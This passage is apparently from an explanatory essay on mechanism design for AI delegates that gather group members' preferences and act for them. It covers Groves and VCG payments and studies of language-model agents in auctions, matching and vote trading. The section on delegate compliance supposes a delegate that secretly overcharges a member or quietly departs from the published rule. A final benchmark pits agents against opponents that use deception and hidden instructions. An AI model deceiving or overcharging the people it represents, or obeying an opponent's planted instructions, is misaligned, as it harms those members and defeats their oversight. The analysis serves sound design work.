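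For example, a client might have a value of 200. If she reports it honestly, a model that plays well bids 100, and the rule cuts this to 64. If she claims a value of 375, the model bids 188, and the rule cuts this to about 99, almost exactly the bid she wants. Exaggerating raises her expected gain from 29.0 to 33.3.

Honest reporting fell short of the best available result with every model. The best report averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value, depending on the model. The largest average shortfall was 5.79, about 15% of what a client could earn with ideal bids.

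The spending rule caused most of this. Seventeen of the models bid half the reported value at every report Dube tried, up to the rival's maximum of 300, so without the rule their clients would have done best to report honestly. The rule also made exaggeration worthwhile in a second-price auction, where honesty would otherwise have been best.

A limit does not have to tempt clients to lie. When Dube let five of the models choose from a short list of permitted bids, four picked the best one for an honest client, so she had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The fifth, GPT-4o, usually bid too much, so its client would have done better to understate her value. Telling the five models the formula for the cut worked less well, because three made mistakes when adjusting their bids for it.

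A flat maximum bid of 40 also removed clients' temptation to lie with all 25 models, but only because no report could get them a better bid. It left clients worse off by 16.2 on average.

### Whether agents exaggerate for their members

Personal agents do not by themselves give the group honest reports. If the group adds up free reports, Chloe can honestly tell a loyal agent that she would lose $40, but the agent will then exaggerate for her and claim $60. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a loyal agent has no reason to change the figure she gives it.

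Whether language models vote strategically is partly an open question. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 600 small elections under five voting rules. A model is shown its assigned preferences and the other four ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could cast. In half of the elections, the model can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences, and a random ballot achieves this in 22% of those. The paper gives no results for language models, so it does not yet answer the question.

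*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested models on a related task. Agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted rankings to match five applicants with five places, such as jobs or schools. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

The agents were honest almost all the time under two strategy-proof methods. In one, applicants choose in random order. In the other, deferred acceptance, each place provisionally keeps its best applicants until no new applications come in. The agents often misreported under the Boston mechanism, where an applicant can lose by wasting her first choice on a popular place, as a loyal agent should when lying helps the applicant it represents.

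The results did not always follow the theory. Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, is also strategy-proof, but the share of Gemini agents' reports that were honest under it was mostly only 70–90%. Agents also told the truth less often when the task was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was the same. Better models than these two have since been released, and GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so newer agents may make fewer mistakes. Agents in these matching problems submitted only rankings, so the results offer little evidence about how they would report the strength of their preferences.

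An agent also needs accurate information about how much its member cares. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 students each trained an agent to vote for them on shareholder proposals. The agents matched the students' own votes 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes. The student who trained one of them had asked for harder questions on subjects where the agent had little information, and the student who trained the other had told it to challenge his answers.

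The agents then traded votes for tokens in a mock legislature. One sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other issues, much as a member with voice credits should. But many agents paid for votes they already had, and one abandoned the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had taught the agent what she believed but not how strongly. The tokens were worth nothing outside the exercise, so the trades are weak evidence of how agents would behave with real stakes.

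### One delegate for the whole group

The same reasoning extends to a single delegate that hears from everyone. Dube does not analyse this case, so what follows is an inference from the formula.

If Chloe would lose $40 and the delegate simply adds up the reports, she gains $40 by claiming she would lose $60. From her point of view, the delegate falls $40 short when she reports honestly. The delegate has made no mistake, because it serves the group's total, and no agent can serve both Chloe and the total when they conflict.

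Groves payments remove the conflict. Chloe then ends up $10 ahead if the deal goes through, so the delegate's choice is also best for her and its shortfall is zero.

A delegate that adds its own idea of fairness, even a good one, can undo a guarantee of honesty, because the payments have to match what the delegate does. Suppose it refuses any deal that costs someone more than $30 but still makes Groves payments. If Chloe reports her loss honestly, the delegate rejects the deal and she gets nothing. If she claims to lose only $30, it accepts and she ends up $10 ahead, so she understates her loss. A group that wants its delegate to protect individual members should write that protection into the rule and design the payments around it.

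Members need no payments to be honest with the delegate if they all want the same thing from it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard model of communication. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a free message that nobody can verify. The listener wants to choose an action equal to the number, while the sender wants an action higher by a fixed amount b. If b is zero, the sender can reveal the number exactly.

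If b is small, some information still gets through. Suppose every number is equally likely, b is 0.1, and the sender says only "low" or "high". If "low" means below 0.3, the listener's best response is 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". A sender with exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so senders below 0.3 prefer to say "low" and those above it prefer to say "high". If members want only slightly more weight than a delegate would give them, a delegate that uses no payments might likewise learn who cares a little and who cares a lot, but it could not trust precise figures.

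### Learning intensities from comparisons

Groves payments need a dollar value from each member, which many people cannot supply. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) instead ask people to choose between pairs of options. Their example is an electricity grid that needs households to adjust their heating. People struggle to put a dollar value on an adjustment, but they can say which of two they would prefer.

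Their method has three steps:

- It picks the comparisons that will reveal most about each person's costs.
- It estimates those costs from the answers.
- It chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total cost and calculates VCG payments from the same estimates.

The estimates rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person choosing between two options picks the one worth $1 more to her 73% of the time, and one worth $3 more 95% of the time. The method also assumes that a person's cost is a weighted sum of known features of the plan.

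Under these assumptions, the mechanism is approximately strategy-proof. With high probability, the most a person can gain by answering dishonestly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons. The same bound limits how much an honest person can lose by taking part, provided that leaving everyone alone would harm nobody. The group could lose more, because everyone's estimation errors add up.

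In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, overstating costs raised a household's payoff by up to 0.22 if the grid paid whatever people appeared to demand. With VCG payments, the largest gain from the lies tested was 0.03. When the same people take part repeatedly, the method alternates between asking questions and using the answers, and the average gain from lying falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds.

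The method's weak point for a group is how it measures intensity. It treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences and assumes that the amount of randomness in each person's choices is known. If Chloe thinks carefully and 88% of the time picks the option worth $1 more to her, the delegate will conclude that it is worth $2 more. The method may also repeat the same few comparisons many times, and someone who remembers her earlier answers and repeats them will seem to care enormously. Including sums of money among the options could help set the scale. As Landolt and colleagues acknowledge, the mechanism also inherits VCG's budget problem.

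Training a language model on people's feedback raises the same problem of combining reports. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let labelers spread probabilities over several answers instead of picking one. A labeler who slightly prefers an answer might give it 60%, but could claim 100% to pull the combined result towards her view. They assume quasilinear utility and impose a cost on each labeler that makes honest probabilities her best report. This could suit a company that can adjust what it already pays its labelers. It is harder to use with volunteers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues doubted for practical reasons that payments would often work in this setting.

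### Members who say too little

Members may also withhold information because explaining themselves takes effort. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people who each choose how much to tell an AI representative. The AI fills the gaps with a default guess, and the group adopts the average of the two resulting positions. Each member's loss is the squared distance between the decision and what she wants, plus the effort of explaining.

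Suppose the default exchange rate is 5 and a member reveals a share α of her preference. Let the cost of revealing that share be −ln(1 − α), one of the forms Chen and colleagues use.

| Preferred rates | Share each member reveals | Group's rate | Average of their true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| 8 and 8 | 67% | 7 | 8 |

The two members who disagree reveal more than the two who agree, because each is trying to offset the other. The two who agree each rely on the other to explain, and end up with a rate that neither wants. A delegate should therefore be wary of a group that seems content with its default.

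Chen and colleagues prove that nobody reveals everything, but this follows from their assumption that complete disclosure is infinitely costly. They find that AI representatives can still leave the group better off overall when taking part in person is costly enough.

Members in this model can withhold information but cannot lie. Dube's formula suggests they would exaggerate if they could. A member who prefers 8 and reveals two thirds of her preference gets a representative that argues for 7. If she claimed to prefer 9.5 with the same amount of detail, it would argue for 8. Some exaggeration may therefore be an attempt to correct for an AI that pulls everyone towards the average.

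### Values inferred from behavior

People change their behavior when they know an algorithm is learning their preferences from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people used a music player. Those who were told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not.

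In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did such things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that the platform would not play too many similar ones. These listeners hide that they like a song because showing it would get them worse recommendations. Chloe has the same problem with the agent that halves her reports.

These people were trying to help an algorithm serve them better, whereas Chloe might walk in the woodland more often just to outweigh Ana and Ben. Records from before anyone knew about the decision would be harder to distort, and so would choices that take a lot of time or money to fake. But some members may object to being judged on old records, because they did not know their behavior would count.

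### Whether the delegate follows the rule

All these guarantees depend on the delegate applying the published rule. Dube states this assumption and describes certifying an agent's loyalty as an open problem.

Suspicion alone can make members lie. If Chloe believes that the delegate discounts large claims by half, she will report a loss of $80 when her true loss is $40. If she is wrong, she pays a Clarke tax of $50 to avoid a $40 loss, and Ana and Ben lose a deal worth $50 to them.

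The delegate could also cheat in a way that Chloe cannot see. Suppose her loss is $60 and she blocks the deal. She should pay $50, but the delegate could claim that Ana and Ben had reported a total of $59 and charge her that much. She would still rather pay than let the deal go through, and she could not detect the overcharge without seeing their reports. Publishing every report would expose the fraud, but it would also help members enforce secret deals with each other.

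Even if everyone is honest, the wording of an AI delegate's instructions can change what it recommends. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes a language model that advised on 35 shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with a leading advisory firm on over 90% of them. Small changes in wording, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often it agreed. Whoever writes a delegate's instructions may therefore influence the group's decisions without changing the official rule for making them.

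A group can reduce this risk by limiting what the language model does. The model could help members work out what a deal is worth to them, and an ordinary program could then add up the numbers and calculate the payments. Members or an auditor could check that program by running it again.

The part of the delegate that talks to members needs a different test. Dube suggests estimating an agent's shortfall by giving it a range of reports and checking whether honest ones produce the best results. The group would have to repeat the test after updates, since a provider can change a model without telling its users.

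### Leaks to the other side

A delegate that bargains for the group knows the worst deal its members would accept, which is what the other side most wants to learn. Suppose an outsider would give up to 8 units of Y for one unit of X, and the group would accept anything above its average rate of 5. If the outsider sees the members' honest reports, it will offer barely more than 5, but it would have offered barely more than 7 if every member had overstated their rate by 2.

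Everyone in the group would then get more Y for the same X, including Ana, who would have accepted 2. If members expect a leak, they all have reason to exaggerate in the same direction, although they could ask for more than 8 and lose the deal.

Groves payments do not keep members honest when their reports can leak to an outsider the group is bargaining with. The payments give each member a stake in the group's total benefit, which rises when the outsider believes that the group will hold out for more, so a member can gain by misreporting. The proof that honesty is best assumes that a report affects only the group's decision and the payments, but a leaked report also affects what the outsider believes.

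The safest protection is to collect less information. Dube advises users to tell an agent only what it needs to take the best action. A delegate could ask members whether they would accept the current offer, not what their lowest acceptable offer is. A leak would then reveal less about how much the group might concede. The group could also keep the reports in a separate program that sends the AI negotiator only a decision on whether to accept the current offer.

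A group may not be able to tell from the outcome whether its negotiator served it well. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents against opponents that use tactics such as deception and hidden instructions, and penalizes the agents for what they disclose. It finds that reaching an agreement does not show that the agent represented its user faithfully. In the woodland example, an offer just above 5 would look like a success to members who did not know that the other side would have paid 8.
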